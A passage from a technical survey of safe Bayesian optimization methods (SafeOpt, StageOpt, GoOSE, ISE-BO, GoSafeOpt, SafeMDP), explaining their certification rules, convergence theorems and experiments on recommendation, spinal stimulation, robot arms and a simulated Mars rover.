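The lower bound of 0.5 at the seed certifies every point up to distance 0.5. The reading at 0.5 is higher, so the next expansion is larger and reaches 1.2. After that the function falls toward the threshold and the expansions get smaller. After one reading at 1.3, the lower bound there is 0.06, which is too small to certify the next grid point because $f$ could drop by 0.1 before reaching it. More readings narrow the interval, and after four of them the set grows again. Sui and colleagues describe such a run as a series of stages, in which the certified set stays the same until there is enough evidence to expand it.

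The safe set can't grow past 1.4, because the true value there is 0.08 and even knowing it exactly wouldn't rule out $f(1.5) = -0.02$. The true value of $f(1.5)$ is 0, which is safe, but the learner can't find that out without risking a reading there. The point 1.4 stops counting as an expander after about 26 readings, when its upper bound falls below 0.1. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the learner can stop much sooner. The best reachable value is 0.8, half the global maximum, which lies on the far side of the unsafe valley.

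Besides an unsafe valley, a coarse grid or a large $L$ can stop the safe set from growing. On a grid with spacing $\Delta$, a point can certify its neighbour only if its value exceeds the threshold by at least $L\Delta$. If the engineer in this example had cautiously set $L = 2$, the set would end at 1.3, and with $L = 5$ it would end at 0.9. With $L = 10$ the learner could never leave the seed, though a finer grid would let the set expand slowly. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) notes that a poor initial set combined with cautious settings can similarly leave the search stuck at the best point of a small region.

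### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem assumes that $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ and an RKHS norm within the stated bound, that the noise satisfies the conditions of the confidence bound, and that every seed point is safe. With probability at least $1-\delta$, both of these statements then hold:

- $f(x_t) \ge h$ in every round
- $f(\hat{x}_t) \ge f^*_\varepsilon - \varepsilon$ in every round from $t^*$ on

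Here $t^*$ is the smallest number of rounds for which

$$\frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}\gamma_{t^*}} \ge \frac{C_1\left(|\bar{R}_0(S_0)| + 1\right)}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad C_1 = \frac{8}{\ln(1+\sigma^{-2})},$$

where $\beta$ is the square of the confidence multiplier, $\gamma$ is the information gain and $|\bar{R}_0(S_0)|$ is the number of points in the reachable set.

The proof of safety is short. If $x'$ is newly certified, some certified point $x$ satisfies

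$$h \le \ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \le f(x) - L\,d(x,x') \le f(x').$$

The first inequality is the certification rule. The second holds because the lower bound at $x$ is correct, which follows from the norm bound and the noise assumption. The third is the Lipschitz assumption. The seed has to be safe because SafeOpt starts with $h$ as the lower bound there, and if that bound were false, the argument would fail at the first step.

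*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) avoids a separate guess for the Lipschitz constant by replacing $L\,d(x,x')$ in the reachability operator with the RKHS norm times the kernel metric. The same assumption about the RKHS norm then supports both the confidence intervals and the expansion of the safe set.

*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) gives the longer argument for near-optimality, for a generalization with several constraints. While the certified set stays the same, the intersected intervals, $G_t$ and $M_t$ can only shrink, so the width of the interval at the next trial never increases during a stage. This width can't stay large indefinitely, because every trial at an uncertain point adds to the information gain, which is bounded. Over $N$ trials in one stage, the squared widths at the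 tried points sum to at most $C_1\beta\gamma$, so the last squared width is at most $C_1\beta\gamma/N$. After about $C_1\beta\gamma/\varepsilon^2$ trials, every interval in $G_t \cup M_t$ is at most $\varepsilon$ wide.

Suppose some uncertified point $x'$ belongs to $R_\varepsilon(S_t)$ at this moment. Then some certified point $x$ satisfies $f(x) - \varepsilon - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$. The upper bound at $x$ is at least $f(x)$, so $x$ is an expander and its interval is at most $\varepsilon$ wide. Its lower bound is therefore at least $f(x) - \varepsilon$, so $x'$ can be certified. Hence either the set grows, or it already contains all of $\bar{R}_\varepsilon(S_0)$.

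Once the safe set stops growing, the best certified point is still among the possible maximizers, because its upper bound is at least its true value and no certified point's correct lower bound can exceed that value. When its confidence interval is at most $\varepsilon$ wide, its lower bound is within $\varepsilon$ of the best certified value. SafeOpt returns a point whose lower bound is at least as high, so the true value of that point is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

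The theorem's bound on the number of trials depends on the size of the reachable set because each stage adds at least one point. As long as the intervals are correct, the certified set stays within $\bar{R}_0(S_0)$, so the number of expansions cannot exceed the number of points there. The theorem multiplies that number by the trials needed for one stage. The resulting bound is very pessimistic because a single reading often certifies many points, as the reading at 0.5 did in the example.

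The example has 15 reachable points. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a fixed multiplier of 2 and an information gain of 5, which is far too low for a long run, the formula gives about 43,000 trials. With the multiplier that the 2015 theorem prescribes, it gives more than 400 billion. Halving the grid spacing nearly doubles either figure, even though the function is the same. The second half of the theorem is therefore useful as a proof that the search does not get stuck, but not as an estimate of how many trials are needed.

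SafeOpt always has a finite $t^*$ because the information gain on a finite set grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of trials. Some later variants lack this guarantee. In the scenario-programming paper, for example, $t^*$ is finite only if the confidence factor grows no faster than $\sqrt{t}$, which the paper does not prove.

### Certifying with the GP alone

So far the GP has supplied bounds at certified points, and only the Lipschitz constant has carried safety to new ones. But the GP also gives a lower bound at every uncertified point. Sui and colleagues describe a variant that accepts $x'$ if either test succeeds:

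$$\max\{\ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x'),\; \ell_t(x')\} \ge h.$$

In the one-reading example from the start, a reading of 1 at the seed gives a lower bound of 0.79 there, so the Lipschitz test with $L = 1$ certifies points within 0.79 of the seed. The GP's own lower bound stays positive only within 0.46. For $L$ above about 1.7, the GP test reaches farther, so the variant is less sensitive to an overcautious $L$. Its convergence bound is worse, with $|D|$ in place of $|\bar{R}_0(S_0)| + 1$, because the GP may certify points outside the reachable set, and then only the size of $D$ limits the number of expansions.

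Much practical work removes the Lipschitz test by setting $L = \infty$, because a Lipschitz constant is hard to choose and the kernel already encodes a smoothness assumption. The safety guarantee still holds, since the confidence intervals hold at all points simultaneously. But the definition of expanders no longer works. With an infinite $L$, no certified point could help certify another, so $G_t$ would always be empty.

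Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, fill this gap by testing a hypothetical reading at each candidate. They add a noiseless reading equal to the candidate's upper bound to the data, recompute the GP, and check whether any new point would be certified safe. In the one-reading example, the upper bound at 0.4 is 1.70. An exact reading of 1.70 there would certify points up to about 1.57, so 0.4 is an expander. The actual reading of 1 moved the boundary only to 0.97.

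This test takes more computation, since it needs a new GP calculation for every candidate. But the algorithm doesn't have to find all the expanders, because it only tries the most uncertain one.

The GP-only version has weaker theoretical guarantees. The 2016 paper proves that this version is safe, but says it is difficult to prove that it explores the whole reachable set. The GP-only version also stops intersecting successive confidence intervals, so a point certified as safe can lose its certification after a lower-than-expected reading. This is sensible on a real machine, but it breaks the convergence proof, which relies on the safe set never shrinking.

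### Several constraints and changing conditions

To separate safety from performance, Berkenkamp and colleagues pose the problem as

$$\max_{a} f(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i(a) \ge 0 \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, q,$$

where $a$ is a setting and each $g_i$ is a separate unknown safety function. One of them might be the smallest distance to an obstacle during a flight. Their algorithm, SafeOpt-MC (for multiple constraints), takes $q + 1$ readings in every trial, one for the objective and one for each constraint.

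A single GP can model all these functions if its input includes the index of the function as well as the setting. The kernel can then express correlations between the functions, so a reading of one narrows the interval of another. SafeOpt-MC certifies a setting only if it passes the Lipschitz test for every constraint, though the supporting point may differ between constraints. The objective alone determines the possible maximizers. A setting counts as an expander if an optimistic reading of *any one* constraint there would let some uncertified setting pass that constraint's test. Another constraint may still block the expansion, but the only harm is extra trials.

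The next trial uses the setting with the widest interval for any of the functions. If the objective takes values in the hundreds and a constraint is a fraction of a metre, the objective will always have the widest interval, so Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest rescaling the data or scaling the widths by the prior variances. The theorem carries over almost unchanged, except that the information gain is now counted over $q + 1$ readings per trial.

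Conditions outside the learner's control can also affect safety. A drone may respond differently when its battery is low, and its controller may be fine at one speed and dangerous at another. The paper calls such variables contexts. The GP takes the context $z$ as an additional input, usually with a product kernel

$$k\big((a,z),(a',z')\big) = k_a(a,a')\,k_z(z,z'),$$

so that two trials are strongly correlated only if both their settings and their contexts are similar. In each round the environment or the user fixes $z$, and the algorithm chooses $a$ from the settings that it has certified for that context.

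If both kernels are squared exponential, a change of context has the same effect as a change of setting. One reading of 1 with a multiplier of 2 would certify the same setting in contexts up to 0.46 context lengthscales away. Data from slow flights can give the drone a safe starting point at a somewhat higher speed. The lengthscale of $k_z$ is then also a safety assumption, since too long a lengthscale would certify settings at speeds where they fail.

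The algorithm can always encounter a context for which no setting is certified. The theorem assumes this never happens. In practice, the algorithm would have to stop and query an expert, or the user would have to supply a safe seed for every context in advance.

For each context, the theorem guarantees a near-optimal setting after enough visits to that context. Its bound does not account for what the learner gains from other contexts. Visits to other contexts loosen the bound because they raise the multiplier, although in practice they usually speed up learning.

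### The 2015 experiments

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with GP-UCB and with Safe-UCB, which applies GP-UCB's rule only to certified points. Safe-UCB therefore has the same protection as SafeOpt but does not choose points to expand the safe set.

The first experiment used 100 random functions on a 50 × 50 grid over the unit square, drawn from a GP with a squared exponential kernel. For each function, every algorithm started from 100 different safe seeds and ran for 100 trials. On average, SafeOpt came closer to the best safely reachable value than Safe-UCB did. Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck because points at the edge of the certified set often have values just above the threshold. It doesn't sample these low-valued points, so it never finds the better region beyond them. GP-UCB found values higher than the best safely reachable one because it could sample in unsafe regions, and many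 of its trials were unsafe.

SafeOpt and Safe-UCB very rarely sampled a value below the threshold, but the conditions were ideal. The functions came from the same GP that the learner used as its model, and the Lipschitz constant came from the slopes of functions drawn from that GP. The 2015 paper shows the distribution of sampled values, not the share of runs with an unsafe trial, which is what $\delta$ limits. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) also note in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that the 2015 paper does not report its exact settings. They infer from its descriptions that it used a heuristic in place of the theorem's multiplier. If so, the experiment did not test the guarantee, which depends on that multiplier.

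The second experiment used MovieLens, a collection of ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people. Sui and colleagues described each film by 20 numbers learned from a group of training users, and modelled a new user's ratings as a linear function of those numbers. The threshold was the average rating. An algorithm could recommend only films that the user had already rated, and it received the recorded rating as feedback. GP-UCB made its first unsafe recommendation much earlier than SafeOpt and Safe-UCB. For the user whose seed was *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt went on to recommend *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all above the threshold. Across users, though, SafeOpt and Safe-UCB occasionally recommended a film below it. This is to be expected, since people's tastes don't follow a linear model exactly and the guarantee weakens when the model is only approximately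 right.

The third experiment used records of 351 spinal stimulations in rats with spinal cord injuries, covering 126 electrode configurations. Four numbers described the electrode positions in each configuration, and the response was the electrical activity of leg muscles. The algorithms chose among the recorded configurations and received the recorded responses, so their choices required no new stimulations. GP-UCB soon violated the safety limit, while SafeOpt and Safe-UCB explored a large part of the reachable set.

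This replay is limited evidence for use in patients. The team fitted the kernel to data from the 351 stimulations, which a physician would not have before treating a new patient. They also measured safety indirectly, counting a configuration as safe if it produced enough muscle activity, on the grounds that bad configurations are often painful. Muscle activity was the objective as well, so the experiment could not show what happens when a strong response hurts.

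SafeOpt and Safe-UCB use the same test to decide which points are safe to try, but SafeOpt also deliberately searches for expanders. That search made a clear difference only on the random functions, where better values could lie beyond a low-valued edge of the safe set. On the film ratings, SafeOpt reached only slightly more of the safe set than Safe-UCB, and on the spinal data the average responses under the two rules were nearly the same.

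## Which safe point to try next

SafeOpt is safe because it tries only certified points. The rule for choosing among them affects only how fast it learns, so researchers are free to change that rule, and most of SafeOpt's successors change little else. The exceptions are GoSafe and GoSafeOpt, which deliberately try uncertified points and so need a new proof of safety.

### Expanding first and optimizing later

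When SafeOpt has several functions to learn, it has to compare interval widths that may have no common scale, such as those for gripping force and temperature. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, avoid the comparison by splitting the run in two. Their algorithm, StageOpt, first ignores the objective and tries the expander with the widest interval for any safety function:

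$$x_t = \arg\max_{x \in G_t}\; \max_i\, w_t^i(x).$$

Once all these intervals are narrower than a tolerance $\varepsilon$, or a fixed number of rounds has passed, StageOpt runs GP-UCB inside the certified set. This separation lets a physician ask only whether a stimulation is comfortable in the first stage and assess its effectiveness later. The second stage can also use a different optimizer, such as one that learns from a patient's preferences between two stimulations.

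The safety proof is the same as SafeOpt's, except that it uses Chowdhury and Gopalan's multiplier instead of the much larger one from 2015. The theory doesn't guarantee fewer trials than SafeOpt, because the bound for the expansion stage has the same form as SafeOpt's and the second stage adds a bound of its own. With $B = 1$, noise of 0.1, $\delta = 0.05$ and the information gain held at 5, the second stage alone needs about 32,000 trials to guarantee a value within 0.1 of the best certified one.

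In simulations, Sui, Zhuang and colleagues drew 30 combinations of objective and safety functions on a 25 × 25 grid and ran each algorithm for 100 trials from 10 seeds. StageOpt's expansion stage ended when the certified set had not grown for ten trials, or after 80 trials at the latest. StageOpt enlarged the set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good values sooner, although the two were close with only one safety function. The safety functions had a tenth of the objective's amplitude, which favours StageOpt unless SafeOpt compares rescaled widths.

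The team also used a preference-based StageOpt with a tetraplegic patient, in 564 gripping trials over ten weeks. The algorithm tried no unsafe stimulation pattern. The physicians were confident that it had covered the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and after about 400 its results were better than those from the physicians' best choice. The patient may also have improved with practice, but the method assumes that the response to stimulation stays the same.

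### Expanding only on request

Mapping the whole safe region took more than half of that patient's trials. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, argue that much of this mapping is often unnecessary, because the best setting may be far from most of the boundary. Their algorithm, GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration), uses an ordinary optimizer that doesn't account for safety to search for good settings, and expands the certified set only when that optimizer picks a point outside it.

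GoOSE keeps an optimistic set alongside the certified one. A point belongs to the optimistic set if it could still be certified later, supposing that the safety function is as high as its upper bounds allow. The definition applies the test $u_t(z) - L\,d(x,z) - \varepsilon \ge h$ repeatedly, starting from the certified set. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. The optimizer names the point $x^*$ in the optimistic set that it would most like to try.
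2. If $x^*$ is certified, GoOSE tries it and passes the result back.
3. If not, GoOSE ranks the undecided points, for example by the length of the path from each of them to $x^*$. It takes the highest-ranked target that a good reading at some certified point could certify, and measures the most uncertain of the certified points that could do this.
4. GoOSE repeats step 3 until $x^*$ either becomes certified or drops out of the optimistic set. In the second case the optimizer has to choose again.

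Step 3 excludes certified points whose values GoOSE has already estimated to within $\varepsilon$. If every target has the same rank, the rule reverts to undirected expansion. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) also uses "undirected" for the defect in SafeOpt that GoOSE addresses.

In the worked example with the unsafe valley, one reading at the seed certifies every point up to 0.5, where the best reachable value lies. An optimizer that selects 0.5 can evaluate it on the second trial. If it never selects a point farther out, the repeated readings at 1.3 and 1.4, at the edge of the valley, are unnecessary. But the highest value overall is at $x = 4$, and if the optimizer selects that point, GoOSE tests the same edge that SafeOpt would have. Because GP-UCB is optimistic, it often selects such points early on.

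The safety proof again relies on lower bounds and the Lipschitz constant, but GoOSE uses the bounds more fully. If the lower bound at each point in a chain certifies the next point as safe, GoOSE certifies the whole chain at once, whereas the one-step rule needs a new round for each link. The worst-case number of trials has the same form as SafeOpt's. Turchetta and colleagues also prove that the optimizer ends up making the choices it would have made if it had known a suitable safe set from the start, so the optimizer's performance guarantee holds on that set.

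With GP-UCB, GoOSE's regret fell faster than that of SafeOpt and StageOpt on 40 random functions of one variable and 10 of two variables, where each function was both objective and constraint. The gap was larger in two dimensions, where more of the safe set's boundary is irrelevant to the optimum. Regret depends on the value at the current trial, so SafeOpt and StageOpt have high regret whenever they sample the low-valued boundary, even if they have already found the best point. The experiments used a fixed multiplier of 3 and the GP's lower bounds instead of the Lipschitz test, so they didn't test the theorem's guarantee.

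### Choosing by information about safety

SafeOpt, StageOpt and GoOSE all choose from a finite list of candidates, which is awkward when the settings are continuous. Lee and Chanona (2025) raise this objection for chemical processes in *Safe Bayesian Optimization in Process System Engineering*. They adapted four methods to the William Otto reactor, a standard test problem: SafeOpt, GoOSE, a GP method that searches within a trust region, and StableOpt, which looks for settings that stay good under adversarial disturbances. They compared the methods on convergence speed, handling of unknown constraints, practicality and robustness. They also object that SafeOpt, GoOSE and StableOpt cannot handle several safety constraints, which is true of the 2015 SafeOpt but not of SafeOpt-MC.

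Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, remove both the grid and the Lipschitz constant. They also criticize choosing trials by interval width. A wide interval shows that the learner knows little about the value at that point, but the learner needs to find out whether *other* points are safe. Their rule, information-theoretic safe exploration (ISE), which they first proposed in 2022, directly measures how much a trial at one point would reveal about the safety of others.

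For any point $z$, the GP gives a probability that $z$ is safe. The entropy $H_n(z)$ of that yes-or-no outcome is greatest, at $\ln 2$ or 0.69 nats, when both answers are equally likely, and approaches zero as the answer becomes certain. ISE picks the certified point $x$ whose reading $y$ should reduce the entropy most at some $z$:

$$\alpha(x) = \max_z \Big( H_n(z) - \mathbb{E}_y\big[H_{n+1}(z \mid x, y)\big] \Big).$$

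The expectation has no closed form, so Bottero and colleagues approximate the entropy. With the safety threshold at zero,

$$H_n(z) \approx \ln 2\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\pi \ln 2}\,\frac{\mu_n(z)^2}{\sigma_n(z)^2}\right),$$

which turns the expectation into a Gaussian integral with an exact solution.

In the example with a single reading of 1 at the origin, the certified points run from −0.46 to 0.46. The model gives the point $z = 1$ a 23% chance of being unsafe, so the entropy there is 0.53 nats. The table shows how much a second reading should reduce it.

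| Second reading at | Standard deviation before the reading | Expected reduction at $z = 1$ (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| 0.46, with ten times the sensor noise | 0.45 | 0.04 |

With equal noise everywhere, ISE and interval width both favour the edge. They differ in the last row, where the sensor is much noisier on the right than on the left. The intervals at the two edges are still equally wide, so SafeOpt ranks them equally, while ISE selects the left edge because a reading there gives more information.

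To find a good setting as well as a large safe set, Bottero and colleagues combine ISE with max-value entropy search, which picks the reading that gives the most information about the objective's best value. The combined algorithm, ISE-BO, computes both information gains at every certified point and tries the point where either gain is largest. This works best when the objective and the constraint have similar scales, which is a milder form of the problem that StageOpt avoids. ISE-BO also has to search over $x$ and $z$ together, which doubles the number of variables in each search.

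ISE certifies points with the GP's lower bound alone, like the later versions of SafeOpt, so its safety proof needs the norm bound and the noise assumption but no Lipschitz constant. ISE also has a proof that it explores everything it safely could, which GP-only SafeOpt lacked. This proof redefines the reachable set in terms of what every GP with correct intervals would certify, and it covers only finite domains, although the algorithm also runs on continuous ones. ISE's bound on the number of trials grows exponentially as the required accuracy gets finer, while SafeOpt's grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. In the journal version, published under the same title, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2026) claim that the method can learn the best safely reachable value to any precision.

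Bottero and colleagues found ISE-BO about as good as SafeOpt on 50 random two-dimensional problems with 100 trials each. Both had an average violation rate of 0.001, compared with 0.379 for max-value entropy search without a safety constraint. ISE-BO did better in four and six dimensions when the noise differed between two halves of the domain, as expected from the example. So for ordinary problems with uniform noise, the main advantage of ISE is that the engineer doesn't have to guess a Lipschitz constant. In a one-dimensional test where the path to the optimum ran close to the threshold, SafeOpt explored that path well only when this constant had a suitable value.

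### When a goal saves trials

Bottero and colleagues agree with Turchetta and colleagues that learning the whole safe set is often wasteful. GoOSE's worst-case bound has the same form as SafeOpt's, so the evidence for savings has to come from experiments.

Turchetta and colleagues simulated 800 grid worlds in which a robot had to find a safe path to a given square. GoOSE needed 40% as many samples as the 2016 method for Markov decision processes, which explores without a goal. On maps of Mars, it needed 30% as many. An older goal-directed method, which isn't guaranteed to find a path when one exists, needed 38% there. Most of the saving on Mars therefore seems to come from having a goal rather than from how GoOSE pursues it.

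In optimization the location of the goal is unknown, and favoring the settings that look best can stop the safe set from growing. Bottero and colleagues show this with max-value entropy search restricted to certified points. When the objective and the constraint were the same function, it did as well as ISE-BO and SafeOpt, because the optimum often seemed likely to be near the edge of the safe set. When they were independent functions, it did very badly. In one illustration, the best safe setting lies beyond the right edge of the certified set, but the objective is low at that edge, so the algorithm keeps sampling on the left and never certifies the region with the best setting. Safe-UCB got stuck in the 2015 experiments for a similar reason.

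GoOSE largely avoids this problem because its optimizer can select points outside the certified set, but it still depends on the optimizer to select them. Suppose the objective's GP has too long a lengthscale and predicts from a few poor readings that everything past the right edge is poor too. The optimizer then never selects a point there, and GoOSE leaves the region uncertified. This doesn't violate GoOSE's guarantees, which only cover how it handles the points its optimizer selects. SafeOpt and StageOpt would have taken readings along that edge, which might have corrected the model.

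Directing expansion toward a goal therefore helps most when the safe region has a long boundary, good settings lie near only a small part of it, and the model of the objective is accurate enough to identify that part. When the model is poor, some undirected expansion is worthwhile.

### Crossing an unsafe gap

None of these rules can take a learner across an unsafe valley like the one in the worked example. To cross one, the learner has to try a setting that may be unsafe. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) makes this possible for controllers by monitoring the machine during the trial and taking over before anything goes wrong.

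GoSafeOpt begins with SafeOpt's local search. During each safe trial, it also records the setting in use and the states the machine passes through. A setting that kept the machine safe throughout a trial would also keep it safe starting from any of those states. Each recorded state therefore has a known backup policy, without any extra trials.

When the local search has finished, GoSafeOpt tries the most uncertain setting outside the certified set. At each measurement of the current state $x$, it looks for a recorded state $x_s$ with a setting $a_s$ such that

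$$\ell(a_s) \ge L_x\big(\|x - x_s\| + r\big) \quad \text{for every constraint.}$$

Here $\ell(a_s)$ is the lower bound on the backup's safety, $L_x$ bounds how fast safety can change with the state, and $r$ is the farthest the state can move between two measurements. If no recorded state passes, GoSafeOpt switches to the backup with the largest remaining margin and marks the setting as failed. It may try that setting again later if new backups make the test easier to pass.

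The proof of safety for these trials is new. Suppose the test fails for the first time at some measurement. A backup passed the test at the previous measurement, so its safety margin covered its distance from the machine plus a further movement of $r$. The machine has moved at most $r$ since then, so that backup is still safe to use. If the test never fails, the machine was safe throughout, and the new setting joins the certified set as a seed for another local search.

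This argument needs more than SafeOpt does:

- The learner must measure the state at regular intervals and know both $r$ and $L_x$.
- The state must contain everything that determines what the machine does next, and every trial must start from the same known state.
- Safety must depend on the worst moment of a trial, such as the smallest distance to a wall. A limit on total energy doesn't qualify, because the new setting and the backup could together use too much even if each would have stayed within the limit alone.

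Noisy state measurements need an extra margin in the test and add to the failure probability.

The test also limits what GoSafeOpt can discover. Suppose the state is a position, the backup is certain to stay at least 0.10 m from the wall, $L_x = 2$ and $r = 0.01$ m. The trial may then continue only while the machine is within 0.04 m of a recorded state. GoSafeOpt can jump to a very different setting, but only if the resulting motion stays close to states it has already recorded. If a robot has always passed a large obstacle on the left, GoSafeOpt cannot in one jump discover a setting that takes it past on the right. The theorem therefore guarantees a near-optimal setting only if the optimum becomes reachable from the certified set at some point in the run.

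An earlier algorithm, GoSafe, also used backup policies to cross gaps. According to Sukhija and colleagues, it actively explored combinations of settings and states on a coarse grid, which becomes difficult with more than three state variables. GoSafeOpt only records the states it encounters, so the number of state variables matters much less.

Before moving to a real robot arm, Sukhija and colleagues compared GoSafeOpt with SafeOpt on a simulated one with six state variables and two tuning parameters. They ran each algorithm 20 times, with 200 trials per run. A grid search had shown that the safe settings formed separate regions. SafeOpt stayed in the region where it started and barely improved on its initial setting, while GoSafeOpt found the other region and came within 0.007 of the best value on the grid. On average, 99.9% of GoSafeOpt's trials were safe, compared with 100% of SafeOpt's.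 The failures occurred during GoSafeOpt's local search, which follows SafeOpt's rules. Sukhija and colleagues expect that SafeOpt would have had similar failures if it had started in the region GoSafeOpt found.

In a second simulated task, with four parameters, the team also ran constrained expected improvement, which discourages unsafe trials but doesn't forbid them. It performed about as well as GoSafeOpt but averaged more than fifteen unsafe trials per run, while GoSafeOpt had none.

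## Reaching a state and being able to return

SafeOpt and its successors can next try any setting certified as safe, whatever they tried before. A rover, however, must drive across other patches of ground to reach the one it will measure, and then it must drive on. Some safe patches are cut off by slopes too steep to cross. Others lie at the bottom of a crater that the rover can enter but not leave.

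A Markov decision process (MDP) describes such a system by a set of states, the actions available in each state, and a rule for the state that follows each action. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause adapted SafeOpt to this setting in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes finitely many states and a known, deterministic rule, so action $a$ in state $s$ always leads to state $\tau(s,a)$. The learner must pass only through states where the safety feature $g(s)$ is at least $h$, but it doesn't know $g$.

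Moldovan and Abbeel already required that the system can always return, but their method solves a large linear program at every time step. SafeMDP needs much less computation because it uses a GP to determine which states are safe and searches the known transitions to find which of those states the system can return from.

### Three tests for a new state

Suppose the learner knows $g$ to within $\varepsilon$ on a set $S$ of states. A new state has to pass three tests. The safety test, $R^{\text{safe}}_\varepsilon(S)$, is SafeOpt's reachability operator under another name: it adds to $S$ every state that the Lipschitz constant certifies from there. In an MDP, reachability means physical movement, and the reach test asks whether one action leads from $S$ to the new state:

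$$R^{\text{reach}}(S) = S \cup \{s : s = \tau(s',a) \text{ for some } s' \in S \text{ and some action } a\}.$$

The return test needs two sets, the home set $\bar{S}$ and the set $S$ of states that the learner may cross on the way there. One step of return is

$$R^{\text{ret}}(S,\bar{S}) = \bar{S} \cup \{s \in S : \tau(s,a) \in \bar{S} \text{ for some action } a\}.$$

Repeating this step, each time with the enlarged set in place of $\bar{S}$, gives $\bar{R}^{\text{ret}}(S,\bar{S})$, the set of states from which some path through $S$ leads to $\bar{S}$. The set stops growing after at most as many steps as there are states, because a shortest path never visits a state twice.

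A state may join the set if it passes all three tests:

$$R_\varepsilon(S) = R^{\text{safe}}_\varepsilon(S) \cap R^{\text{reach}}(S) \cap \bar{R}^{\text{ret}}\big(R^{\text{safe}}_\varepsilon(S),\, S\big).$$

Applying $R_\varepsilon$ to the seed set until nothing changes gives the reachable safe set $\bar{R}_\varepsilon(S_0)$ for an MDP.

A conference reviewer of *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* asked why a learner that is always in a safe state should need to return. One answer is that a safe state can still offer only unsafe moves. The learner could also enter a region where it can move safely forever but never get back to the rest of the map, which would leave the exploration unfinished. The return test rules out both cases, so it also forbids harmless one-way trips, even into a region larger and better than the one left behind.

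### A safe cell that is off limits

A robot moves on six cells. The upper row is A, B, C from left to right, and the lower row is D, E, F, with D below A. The robot can move left and right in both rows. It can drop from any upper cell to the cell below, but the only way up is a ramp from F to C. The threshold is 0, $L = 1$, and distance is the number of cells horizontally plus vertically. The robot starts at A, the only seed. For simplicity, only the Lipschitz test certifies new cells.

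| Cell measured | Lower bound there | Cells that pass the safety test | Cells that pass all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | A, B, D | A, B |
| B | 1.5 | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C |
| C | 1.1 | All six | All six |

After the first reading, D is as certain to be safe as B, and the robot could drop into it immediately. But the only move from D leads to E, which is not yet certified. Unless a reading at D happened to certify E, the robot would have to stay at D or risk moving to E. The reading at B certifies E, but the way back from E goes through F, which is still uncertified, so the robot must still avoid both D and E. The reading at C certifies F, which completes the return route D, E, F, C.

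If the lower bound at C had been 0.6 instead, F would have stayed uncertified. The only way back up from the lower row goes through F, so the robot could never have entered that row. A reading at E might have shown whether F is safe, but the robot may not go to E until F is certified.

### How SafeMDP explores

SafeMDP applies these tests with the GP's lower bounds in place of the true values. It keeps two sets. The set $S_t$ holds every state that passes the safety test from some state in $\hat{S}_{t-1}$, and the smaller set $\hat{S}_t$ holds those that also pass the reach and return tests:

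$$\hat{S}_t = S_t \cap R^{\text{reach}}(\hat{S}_{t-1}) \cap \bar{R}^{\text{ret}}(S_t, \hat{S}_{t-1}).$$

The algorithm picks the expander in $\hat{S}_t$ with the widest confidence interval. It uses Dijkstra's algorithm to find the shortest certified path there, then moves, measures and updates the GP. It stops when no expander has an interval wider than $\varepsilon$.

The path always exists if the seed states are connected to one another through the seed set, as a single seed state always is. Each later state is added to $\hat{S}_t$ only with certified routes in and out, so the learner can travel between any two states of $\hat{S}_t$ without leaving $S_t$.

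Some dangers depend on the action as well as the state. For example, a rover may be able to go down a slope but not up it. SafeMDP handles this by inserting an extra state for each action, which the learner passes through on its way to the next state. The extra state's safety value is that of the action.

The completeness theorem needs the same assumptions about $g$ and the noise as SafeOpt's theorem, along with the connected seed. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every state along the whole path is safe, and after some number of measurements $t_0 \le t^*$,

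$$\bar{R}_\varepsilon(S_0) \subseteq \hat{S}_{t_0} \subseteq \bar{R}_0(S_0).$$

So the learner certifies everything that it could certify with errors up to $\varepsilon$, and nothing beyond what perfect measurements would allow. The bound $t^*$ is the same as SafeOpt's, except that it uses the number of states in $\bar{R}_0(S_0)$ where SafeOpt uses that number plus one, and it is just as pessimistic. It also counts only measurements, while a rover spends most of its time driving between them. Choosing the most uncertain expander makes each measurement as informative as possible but can send the rover back and forth across the map. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, count every time step and have to multiply the bound by the diameter of the MDP, roughly the longest trip between two states. On an open grid of 120 by 70 cells, the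 longest trip is 188 moves.

### The Mars experiment

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause tested SafeMDP on a height map of Mars made from satellite images. The map covered 120 by 70 metres in one-metre cells, and the simulated rover could move up, down, left or right. It was modelled on the Mars Science Laboratory, which can climb slopes of up to 30°, or 0.58 m per move. The experiment used a more cautious limit of 25°, so a move counted as safe if it climbed no more than 0.47 m.

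The GP modelled ground height with a Matérn kernel ($\nu = 5/2$), a lengthscale of 14.5 m and sensor noise of 0.075 m. A height difference is a linear combination of two heights, so the model also gave a confidence interval for the climb in every move.

The rover started on a plain with a hill on one side and a crater on the other. The hill is a problem for the safety test. The crater is a problem for the return test, because every move down into it is allowed and the climb out is too steep. Each algorithm ran for 525 iterations or until its first unsafe action:

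- SafeMDP stayed out of the crater and explored over 80% of the safely reachable area.
- Without expanders, the rover measured the most uncertain safe move each time, much as in the method of Schreiter and colleagues. It was safe but covered only a small part of the area.
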